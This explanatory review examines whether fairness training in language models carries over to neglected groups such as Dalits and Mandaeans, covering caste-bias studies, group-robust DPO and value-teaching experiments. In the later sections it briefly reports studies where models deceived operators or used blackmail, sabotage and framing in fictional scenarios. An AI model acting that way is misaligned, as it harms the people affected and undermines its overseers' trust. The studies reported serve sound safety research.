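Training a model to be fair to one kind of group can make it fairer to others, but not reliably. When researchers trained three models only on questions about gender, the models also did better overall on questions about race, religion and age, but worse on some questions about physical appearance. Developers can't write examples about every group, so a model's fairness toward a rarely mentioned group such as Mandaeans will mostly have to come from examples about other groups.

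Caste is a good test case because bias research has covered it far less than race and gender in the United States. It is a South Asian system of hereditary ranks, which families have traditionally preserved by marrying within their own caste. Brahmins (priests and teachers) traditionally rank first, followed by Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", are outside and below all four.

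Dalits appear far more often than Mandaeans in models' training data. Tests on caste therefore show whether fairness extends to a neglected kind of social division, which is slightly different from whether it extends to a rarely mentioned group.

### Caste stereotypes in older models

In *INDIAN-BHED*, Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2024) compared Indian stereotypes with American ones. They wrote 106 examples about caste and 123 about religion in India, each with one version that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For the American stereotypes, they took 386 examples about race and 159 about gender from an existing dataset. They then measured how often ten models preferred the stereotypical version.

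A model might prefer a sentence about Brahmins only because "Brahmin" is a commoner word than "Dalit". For the open text-generating models, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability of the group's name on its own:

score = ln P(whole sentence) − ln P(group's name)

The table shows the percentage of examples in which a model preferred the stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference.

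| Model | Caste | Religion (India) | Gender (US) | Race (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-2 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.6 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 61.3 | 72.4 | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 56.6 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| Average of all ten | 61.2 | 65.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |

On average, the models favoured Indian stereotypes more than American ones. Khandelwal and colleagues could not say why, but they suggested that the training text might contain more caste bias, that developers might have made less effort to remove it, or that existing methods for removing bias might work less well on it.

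Results varied a lot between models, and four of the ten had a lower score for caste than for both gender and race. Because there were only 106 caste examples, a caste score could also be off by nine or ten points by chance. GPT-3.5 had the most striking gap, but its developer didn't release the probabilities, so the researchers had it fill in a blank instead, without correcting for common names.

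GPT-2 had no preference training and still scored 17 points higher on caste than on race, so fairness training that covered race but not caste can't have caused that gap.

Half of the caste examples associate Brahmins with a good trait, such as learning or purity, and the models' bias was most noticeable in these. Preference data built around attacks, like the Helpful and Harmless dataset, may teach a model not to insult Dalits without teaching it to praise them as readily as Brahmins.

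### Whose weddings does a model write about?

A model can also treat a group unequally by leaving it out. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers sorted the castes into the government's four categories: General (which includes most of the socially dominant castes), Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes (mainly Dalits) and Scheduled Tribes. They compared each category's share with census figures.

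General castes appeared far too often. In birth stories, their share exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

Seth and colleagues also showed GPT-4 its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. For Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story led to overcorrection, with General castes appearing less often than their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes were still overrepresented by 43 points in birth stories after a request for diversity. Hindus remained heavily overrepresented in three of the four states whatever the prompt, and Muslims, about 14% of India's population, hardly appeared.

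Seth and colleagues think the model turns a modest majority in its training text into near-total dominance in its stories because it favours the likeliest continuation. If they are right, adding training text about a small group won't make that group appear in many stories unless a prompt names it. They couldn't compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the stories because they had no access to that data.

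The stories from Odisha are the most relevant to rarely mentioned groups. Scheduled Tribes make up about 22% of the state's population, and requests for diversity produced more stories about them. But the stories used the generic word "tribal" without naming a tribe, and they tended to portray death as a celebration close to nature. "Tribal" looks very much like a default category here. Invented caste names were also most common in the Odisha stories, appearing in 18.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh.

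Marriages between castes were much too common in the stories. Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 in effect picked the bride's and groom's castes separately. If group i has a share p_i of the population, the chance that two independent picks come from different groups is:

P(different groups) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

If couples were paired at random from three groups with shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, about 65% of marriages would be between groups. The rates in GPT-4's stories were mostly close to what random pairing predicts for each state, while a 2012 national survey put actual marriages between castes at about 5%. GPT-4 seems to have used caste names as interchangeable labels, at least in fiction.

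### An instruction to ignore caste

Models apply the caste hierarchy much more strictly when they rate a match. In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) made 25 versions of each of 200 anonymised profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, one for each combination of five castes and five income levels. Five models rated the profiles on a scale of 1 to 10 from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who is open to love but has a traditional family.

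Naik and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, GPT-5-nano answering as a Brahmin man rated a Kshatriya woman 2.7 points below a Brahmin woman for social acceptance, a Vaishya woman 2.9 points below, a Shudra woman 3.2 and a Dalit woman 3.3. Across all castes, each step of distance in the hierarchy lowered a woman's rating by about one point, while having the lowest income instead of the highest lowered it by about a quarter of a point. GPT, Gemini and Llama all strongly favored matches within a caste. BharatGPT, a small model built for Indian users, did not consistently favor such matches but still rated Dalits lower.

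Many traditional families object to such marriages, so a low score for social acceptance may be an accurate prediction rather than a sign of the value a model places on Dalits.

Naik and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama 4 and BharatGPT with an added instruction to ignore caste labels, avoid stereotypes and refuse to adopt biased viewpoints. The table shows how much higher the models rated matches within a caste than matches between castes.

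| Model and point of view | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, man rating women | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4, woman rating men | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| BharatGPT, man rating women | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| BharatGPT, woman rating men | 0.53 | 0.16 |

In Llama 4, the instruction removed about a third of the gap, mostly by reducing the bonus for belonging to the same caste. Ratings still fell with each step of distance in the hierarchy. Naik and colleagues suggest that post-training shaped an outer layer of preferences that responds to instructions, while the graded order underneath came from pretraining.

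This is plausible, but the experiment changed a prompt, not the training. The original request to take the view of someone from a traditional family also stayed in place, so Llama had two conflicting instructions, and its answers may reflect a compromise between them.

### Models that pass explicit tests

Similar layers of bias appear for race and gender, even though developers have tried much harder to reduce bias there. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

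They then adapted a psychological test of associations. A prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and asks the model to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words about home) + (share of Ben's words about work) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect stereotype. If three quarters of Julia's words concern home and three quarters of Ben's concern work, the score is 0.5.

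Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, on 33,600 prompts. They found associations matching 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". When it had to assign two candidates to two jobs, it also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs.

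The result for "white" and "black" probably overstates racial bias, since both words have many other associations in English. The bias was smaller when the researchers used African or Arab names instead. Forced choice also affects the results. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

Even so, GPT-4 rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people" and then chose Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. Training may have taught it to avoid expressing stereotypes but left the association in place. This can't be confirmed from the experiment, because Bai and colleagues didn't test the same models before post-training. But it fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 and Mistral kept most of their covert dialect bias through preference training.

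*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) added caste to a test of this kind. Eleven models answered questions about two people described with either labels, such as "Muslim", or cues, such as "prays namaz". When the text didn't support an answer, the eight open models correctly declined to choose 87% of the time with labels but only 27% with cues. They were right at least 93% of the time with irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, so the cues themselves caused the drop.

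On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully stereotyped), the open models' average bias with cues was 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for social class, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected, although three of the models scored above 0.3 on it.

The models often showed caste bias even when the question named the castes. With these labels, Llama-3.1-8B had a bias score of 0.48 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.41, while each model averaged 0.08 across all categories with labels. When questions used cues instead, adding a fairness instruction and five worked examples to the prompt nearly eliminated bias for gender, region, religion and class, but the caste score was still 0.23.

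These models appear to have learned a rule that depends on recognising certain labels. When a question named people's regions and the text clearly supported the stereotyped answer, some models overcorrected and chose the other person. They didn't do this when cues replaced the labels.

### Evidence from other languages

Fairness training is mostly in English, so it might also fail to carry over to other languages. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, tested this with prompts about caste, religion and other Indian divisions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Across six open models, bias was significantly lower in English than in each of the other languages in pairwise tests.

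The evidence for a gap between languages is weak. Average bias scores ranged only from 1.30 in Hinglish to 1.46 in Bengali, with English at 1.40. The averages count every preference against a stereotype as zero, so a model with erratic preferences can look more biased than a consistent one. The open models included GPT-2, which has no safety training, so its results can't show whether such training carries over. Four commercial models showed the most bias in English, but they only turn text into vectors and don't write answers.

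*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had 23 recent models write over 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and the model supplied the rest. The researchers counted two attributes as associated if they appeared together at least twice as often as expected by chance.

In the results for all languages combined, British volunteers rated 784 associations and judged 118 of them harmful. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten tended to make rich characters Jewish. Every model rated some of its own associations as harmful when asked, so, as with GPT-4 and the management workshop, being able to recognise a stereotype didn't stop a model from using one.

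Harmful associations were usually specific to one language or shared by languages from the same cultural region. They often concerned groups that are prominent where people speak the language. A model that writes fairly about a group in English may therefore stereotype it in Hindi. One would expect this if models learn associations from text in each language and post-training doesn't fully remove them.

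The study's 19 kinds of attribute did not include caste, and its geographical categories were too broad to reveal much about small peoples. For example, four models tended to give characters from Oceania little education, but that category included both Australia and Fiji. The British volunteers may also have missed associations that readers in India would find insulting.

### Training on gender alone

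*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports the most direct test of carry-over. The researchers used DPO to train versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 7,694 pairs of answers about men and women. They then tested the models on questions about other kinds of groups. In half of the questions the text supported a definite answer, and in the other half the right response was that nobody could tell.

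Overall accuracy rose for every kind of group, by an average of 14.5% for Mistral, 7.6% for Llama and 3.7% for Qwen. Most of the gain came from questions with a definite answer. On questions without one, all three models got significantly worse on physical appearance, such as a person's weight, and Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with fairness. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark and had nearly the same format, so the models could have learned how to answer this kind of question. Before the training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and correcting that alone would have raised its score. The models may also have become more likely to choose a person, which would raise scores on questions where the text supports an answer but lower them on the rest.

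*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also reports that reducing one kind of bias sometimes reduced others and sometimes made them worse. In one case, the model's preference for sensible text over nonsense fell by more than 20%. Compassion taught through examples about animals can spread to humans, which is a bigger leap than from gender to race. None of these experiments trained a model on race or gender and then tested it on caste.

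### Why might models do worse on caste?

Post-training may have taught models to be fair about race and gender without changing how they treat caste. Vedula and colleagues' results with labels fit this well, because several models were cautious when a question named a religion or an age group but not when it named a caste. Stereotypes about caste could also have been stronger before post-training, as they seem to have been in GPT-2. Matrimonial advertisements state caste preferences openly, and a model trained on many of them would have learned the hierarchy thoroughly.

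The caste tests may simply be harder than the others. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote their caste sentences with advice from specialists, while crowdworkers wrote the American ones, and the researchers had to discard some that were badly written. Vedula and colleagues used the same format for every category, but they took their caste questions from a newer Indian benchmark and the rest from BBQ. BBQ has been public since 2021, so models may have seen some of its questions in training.

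The newer models responded very differently to named castes than to other named groups, and the most likely explanation seems to be that fairness learned for those other groups only partly carried over to caste. But the same pattern could appear if pretraining created stronger associations for caste and post-training reduced every bias by a similar proportion.

Testing one model before and after post-training would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could use an open model such as Olmo 3 and first search its post-training data for caste, because any improvement would not count as carry-over if the data covered it. They should use the same sentences for race, gender and caste, and compare probabilities, since a pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Carry-over would then be:

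carry-over = (fall in caste bias) / (fall in race bias)

If race bias fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and caste bias from 0.6 to 0.5, carry-over would be 0.25, the fall in caste bias divided by the fall in race bias. Researchers could check whether the caste questions are harder by replacing the castes with the ranks of an invented society and describing its stereotypes in the prompt.

| Explanation | Before post-training | After post-training | With invented ranks |
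|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness didn't carry over | Similar bias for caste and race | Race bias falls much more than caste bias | No difference between the caste and race questions |
| Caste associations were stronger from the start | More bias for caste | Both fall by a similar proportion | No difference |
| The caste questions are harder | More bias for caste | Both fall by a similar proportion | More bias on the caste questions |

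The closest existing comparison covers only race. According to Paraschou and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. When a question was ambiguous, the aligned version often failed to represent race in its early layers, which may have kept its safety behaviour from activating. A learned rule about minorities could fail in the same way for a people rarely named in the training data.

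## What can be done for a group with few examples, or none?

If a model's training data contains a few examples about a group, developers can add more or give the existing ones more weight. If it contains none, the model's treatment of the group depends on values it learned from text about others. Such values seem to extend beyond the groups in the text. In one experiment, training a small model on documents about animal welfare also made it more compassionate toward people, although later training on unrelated questions undid much of its new concern for animals.

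### Adding text or adding weight

For the small island people with five mostly hostile documents, the shrinkage formula gave an estimate of +0.05, based on an average tone of −0.5, a category average of +0.1 and k = 50. A developer could raise the estimate to +0.3 by adding 70 friendly documents with an average tone of +0.5. That is very little text by pretraining standards, but somebody has to write it. If a language model wrote it, the model would probably describe these islanders much as it describes islanders in general, and the new documents would mostly repeat the default.

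Adding text about some groups can also worsen how a model treats others. When Zhou and colleagues gave BERT extra sentences about 20 countries, it became less accurate on the other countries.

Reweighting uses only existing text. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and a developer can multiply the loss on every example about a group by ten. This has much the same effect as showing the model each example ten times. It would backfire for the islanders, because counting the five hostile documents as 50 would make them half of the estimate and move it from +0.05 to −0.20. Reweighting doesn't reduce the role of chance either, since the average tone of five documents is typically off by about 0.31 however heavily a developer weights them.

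A developer could instead delete the hostile documents, which would leave the islanders with the category's +0.1. But the experiment by Tice and colleagues on text about AI systems suggests that adding good text works better than removing bad text. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate of misaligned choices only to 31%, while adding documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%.

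### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group with few examples hardly affects the result. Worst-group training instead minimises the largest average loss of any group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applied this idea to DPO, the method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers. A later survey, *RLHF* (2025), calls the method group-robust DPO and writes its aim roughly as:

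minimise over θ: [ max over w of Σ w_g · L_g(θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss on the examples from group g. The weights w_g are zero or positive and add up to 1. For any model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the weights shift gradually toward the groups with the highest losses, and another term keeps the model close to its starting version.

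Suppose the data has 9,900 examples about Christians and 100 about Mandaeans, and training could produce either of two models.

| | Loss on Christians | Loss on Mandaeans | Average over all examples | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.207 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.252 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training would produce model A, which is slightly better on average but much worse for Mandaeans. Worst-group training would produce model B. Reweighting could too, but only if the developer counted each Mandaean example about ten times or more. Nobody would know that number in advance, whereas worst-group training sets the weights automatically.

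According to the *RLHF* survey, group-robust DPO narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% compared with ordinary DPO, without reducing average performance. The survey covers groups of users. To apply the method to groups that a model writes about, a developer would first have to label each example by the group it concerns, which is difficult because names are hard to match to groups.

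A low loss also doesn't guarantee good treatment. In preference training, it means only that the model agrees with the annotators. If most of the preferred answers about a group were harmful, like many that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's dataset, giving those answers more weight would teach the model to imitate them.

None of this can help a group with no examples. Suppose the data never mentions Samaritans, another small religious community. Their average loss would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the maximum could not include it. Two models could both have exactly the losses of model B even if only one of them insulted Samaritans whenever a user asked about them. Training would not favor the other model. Reweighting fails too, because there are no examples to give more weight.

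### Borrowing from similar words

Reweighting and worst-group training make a model rely more on a group's own examples. A developer can instead strengthen the default. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) describes a way to do this for rare words.

Normally, when a model has to fill a gap and the right word is "known", training raises the probability of "known" at the expense of every other word. In syntactic smoothing, words with a similar grammatical role share the credit:

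target for the right word = 1 − α

target for another word i = α · s(i) / Σ s(k)

Here α is the share that goes to other words, s(i) measures how similar word i is to the right one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. To calculate s, the researchers labelled every word in the training text with one of 12 parts of speech, counted how often each word got each label, and took the cosine similarity of the two words' counts. A rare verb therefore gets a little training whenever a common verb appears, and its vector moves toward the average for verbs.

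They tested this on a small model trained on about 10 million tokens, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". Without smoothing, the model was 9.8 percentage points more accurate when the grammatical sentence had the more common words than when it had the rarer ones. When half of the credit went to similar words, the gap almost vanished (−0.2 points) and overall accuracy rose slightly. But spreading half of the credit evenly over the whole vocabulary also cut the gap to 2.7 points, so most of the reduction didn't depend on which words were similar.

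Parts of speech are too broad to help Mandaeans much, because "Mandaean" would borrow from nouns and adjectives of every kind, including "kettle" and "wooden". A developer could use similarity in meaning instead, so that "Mandaean" borrowed from "Druze" and "Methodist". This would be like raising k in the shrinkage formula, and it would help or harm Mandaeans depending on how the model treats those other groups. The researchers suspect that their method might reduce bias against rare personal names, but they didn't test this. A word that never occurs in the training text has no part-of-speech counts, so the method can't choose words for it to borrow from.

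### Teaching compassion through animals

A group with no examples could benefit if the model learned a value broad enough to cover it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach general compassion using only text about animals. They chose animals partly because developers have given them so little attention in post-training, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

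They had a Gemini model write about 3,000 documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, from a template that combined 50 institutions with 40 subjects. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as a practice of competent institutions that produces better results, without directly urging readers to care about animals. The template also included the claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. In one memo, an ecologist gives a city's planning commission made-up statistics on how well wildlife-friendly building works.

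Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, each about a particular animal, such as yaks on organic farms.

Their test, ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a farmer asks how to schedule an insecticide spray and doesn't mention harm to animals. A Gemini model marked each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria applied. The criteria include offering less harmful alternatives and not suggesting that unfamiliar animals deserve less care.

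The researchers gave the test before and after further training on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals.

| Ordinary samples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave the model a large lead, which disappeared after 5,000 ordinary samples. Most of the lead disappeared in the first 2,500 samples, when the document-trained model lost 29 points, and the rest in the next 2,500, when the other model gained 10 points even though those samples weren't about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this gain is related to the difference in format between the two sets of questions and answers.

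ANIMA scores also depend on how well a model answers questions in general. Llama scored 10.2% before any instruction tuning and between 17% and 20% after 5,000 ordinary samples. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark*, which covers ANIMA under its earlier name, reports that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 79% even though it readily praised a pigskin jacket. Qwen still scored about 56% when told to play an orthodox Cartesian dualist, who believes that animals are machines without minds. Llama's 40.4% is therefore hard to interpret as a level of compassion.

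The comparison between documents and answers is also uneven. The model trained on documents had 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the model trained on answers had 0.19 million, so the documents may have worked better only because there was 27 times as much text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, and it may have given higher scores to answers with phrases that Llama had picked up from the documents. Nobody has checked its judgments against those of human experts. Llama also scored 8 or 9 points lower when Grok or Claude Haiku wrote the documents from the same template than when Gemini did. All of these results come from one small model, and some comparisons depend on a single training run.

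Brazilek and Tidmarsh list among their contributions that the gains survive later training, but they say in their abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples. Both claims have some support, because they concern different comparisons. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the animal documents with documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics. After further training on 5,000 ordinary samples, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, and the model trained on the urban density documents scored 44.8%. So the animal documents had a lasting effect, but the questions and answers about animals may have had one just as large. In the long run, the subject of the training text may matter more than its format.

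### From animals to people and unknown creatures

In the same comparison with urban density, Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked both models a few questions that call for compassion toward people. In one, a user is tired of a homeless person asking for money outside the office. The model trained on animal documents scored significantly higher (p = 0.007), even though those documents contained no appeals for compassion toward humans. The difference was still significant after ordinary training (p = 0.009).

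In another question, a parent asks how to respond to a teenage daughter who has come out as transgender. The control model warned about regretting a transition, while the model trained on animal documents began by acknowledging that this was an emotional time for both parent and daughter. But there were only about five such questions, and both models often wrote gibberish because they had so little training in answering questions, so the difference in scores could partly reflect how often each model made sense.

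Even if the effect is real, humans are not a rare group. Llama had been trained on a great deal of text about people, including homeless and transgender people, and the new documents may have brought out compassion that it had already learned to associate with them. A group that never appeared in the model's training data would be a harder test.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also say that compassion carried over to novel beings, but they provide little evidence for it. In one ANIMA question, a marine biologist asks whether to bring dozens of Klyr back to a laboratory. Klyr are invented crustacean-like creatures that live around deep-sea vents and seem to communicate with pulses of light. An ordinary model listed factors to weigh and left the decision open, while the compassion-trained model put the animals' well-being first and recommended non-invasive methods. The researchers report no separate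 score for this question. When they list the criteria on which the document-trained model beat the one trained on answers, they don't include caution toward novel beings.

The Klyr question also describes creatures that communicate and live in close groups, which gives a model much of the reason to be concerned about them. A model with a default response to intelligent sea animals could answer it well without any general compassion.

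Training on conversations may generalize less. The *Empirical review* trained Qwen3-32B to respond as an opponent of speciesism would to remarks about using animals, but left out remarks about leather, pets and racing. The model then took that view in four of nine replies to remarks on the omitted subjects, and in none of three replies to ordinary requests, such as one for help designing a pig farm.

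### A larger experiment with lasting effects

Tice and colleagues found that the effects of documents can persist through much more post-training. They trained their models on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs. When then prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training had included extra documents about AI behaving well chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving its operators, 9% of the time. A model trained without those documents did so 34% of the time.

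They also tested 1,503 questions that they had deliberately written no documents about. Before post-training, the good documents cut misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, nearly as large a drop as on the questions that the documents covered. This is good evidence that models can apply a value taught through documents to cases that nobody wrote about. Documents about AI behaving badly made the models slightly worse on the questions those documents covered, but no worse on the others.

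Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues mixed theirs into pretraining and midtraining, before any post-training. The amount of text may also matter, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of new documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. However, adding only 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they used documents throughout.

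The kind of later training may also matter. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that training a model to imitate ordinary answers greatly reduced its compassion scores, while reinforcement learning with an AI judge did not.

Both experiments suggest that documents work well when they describe how an AI system behaves. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents that only praised animal welfare with documents claiming that AI assistants care about animals, and the second kind made Llama noticeably more compassionate. A developer who wanted to help unnamed peoples might therefore write about AI assistants that treat unfamiliar peoples fairly. This is a guess, because Tice and colleagues didn't test how their models treated any group.

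### Principles that come with reasons

Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses at several stages of training. The 2023 version was a list of separate principles, which *Living constitutions* (2026) describes as short, rigid rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the new version, Anthropic explains the reasons for most of what it asks of Claude, because it wants Claude to apply broad principles in situations that no rule covers. It keeps strict rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as help with biological weapons.

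Standards such as equal treatment apply to Mandaeans without naming them. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution names no peoples, religions or animal species. The only non-human beings it discusses are AI systems, including Claude, whose moral status it treats as uncertain. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) lists equal treatment, privacy and protection from harm among the constitution's standards. It also says that the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN declaration.

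A rule that includes its reason can cover groups it doesn't name. Suppose a rule forbids a model from mocking Muslims, Jews or Christians. If the rule also explains that mocking people's faith hurts them and encourages others to mistreat them, that reason applies to Mandaeans too, provided the model recognises them as a religious community.

The wording of a principle still limits how far it extends. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a constitution for judging the values in pretraining text, and one of its principles is that every person has worth "regardless of background, ability, or circumstance". This covers every human group, however obscure, but not animals such as lampreys.

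Training can also narrow a broad principle. Claude uses the constitution to write training documents and conversations and to rank possible answers. If it picks characters for those conversations the way GPT-4 did in its stories about Indian weddings, small groups will seldom appear. The model would then learn a principle about everybody mainly from examples about well-known groups.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons help a model behave well in new situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

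A set of conversations one-tenth the size worked just as well, although in these the user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. What the model learned from advising people evidently carried over to its own conduct. However, the explanations may not be the only cause. To get the reasoned examples, Kutasov and colleagues used instructions that also encouraged openness and respect for rules. For the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%.

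Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught, unlike the ordinary questions in the experiment on animals.

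Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Sonnet 4, for example, behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. If the same holds for groups, a model would treat a people that never appears in post-training the way it learned to in pretraining, despite a constitution that promises equal treatment to all. None of these tests measured whether Claude treats Mandaeans as well as Methodists, but the uneven results on caste are a reason to doubt that it always does.

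### Testing a model on a group it never learned about

Researchers can test how a model treats a group with no training documents using only a prompt. They make up a name, say what kind of group it refers to, and compare the model's answers with those about a familiar group. For a real group, they would first have to search the post-training data for all its names, which is possible only with open models. Testing the effect of a few documents requires the pretraining experiment with invented groups described earlier.

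Suppose a city asks a model to help schedule the clearing of a riverbank for a car park. In one version of the prompt, Methodists hold baptisms there. In another, the worshippers are the Sorvani, an invented religious community. In a third, the riverbank has a shed full of unsold Sorvani kettles. This version is a control, because kettles deserve no moral concern. The table shows how often three imaginary models might raise the interests of the Methodists, the Sorvani and the kettles.

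| | Methodists | Sorvani (worshippers) | Sorvani (kettles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 78% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 78% | 75% |

Model 1 extends its concern to an unknown people, while model 2 shows less concern for one. Model 3 expresses concern about anything with an unfamiliar name, so without the kettles it would look just as good as model 1. For this reason, ANIMA includes control questions about things that resemble sentient beings but aren't sentient. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animals and another on answers about animals, and both got all the control questions right.

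The comparison with Methodists is just as necessary. *MORU*, a test developed from the questions about human compassion, asks about organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, digital minds and vulnerable humans. Its 67 questions are each asked in English, Malay and Hindi. Ten models scored between 67.6% and 84.4% overall, but all did poorly on caution toward novel beings. This may mean that models neglect beings they haven't read about, or only that the criterion is hard to satisfy. Asking the same questions about ordinary crabs would help show which explanation is right.

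The wording of a test should not reveal that it is about values. The *Empirical review* used a prompt that told Qwen3 it was a speciesist chatbot, and the model showed slightly more concern for animals, probably because the word "speciesist" triggered its safety training. A prompt that describes the Sorvani as a marginalised minority could have the same effect and hide how the model usually treats them. Researchers should also vary the invented names, as in the pretraining experiment.

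A more realistic test would give the model a task. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* describes an experiment in which ten models had booking tools and a user asked for things to do at a destination. The request did not mention the affected animals or their welfare, so a model had to consider them unprompted. In a version for unfamiliar peoples, the user could ask for a riverside party, and one of the available venues would be next to a Sorvani baptism site. Only the venue's description would mention the baptisms.

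The same prompts could test whether explaining the reasons for a rule leads a model to apply it to groups the rule doesn't name. Researchers could train one copy of a model on rules that protect ten named religions, and another on the same rules plus the reasons for them, keeping the amount of text equal. Both copies should treat the ten religions well. If the reasons help, the second copy should treat the Sorvani better than the first does, but should be no more protective of kettles.
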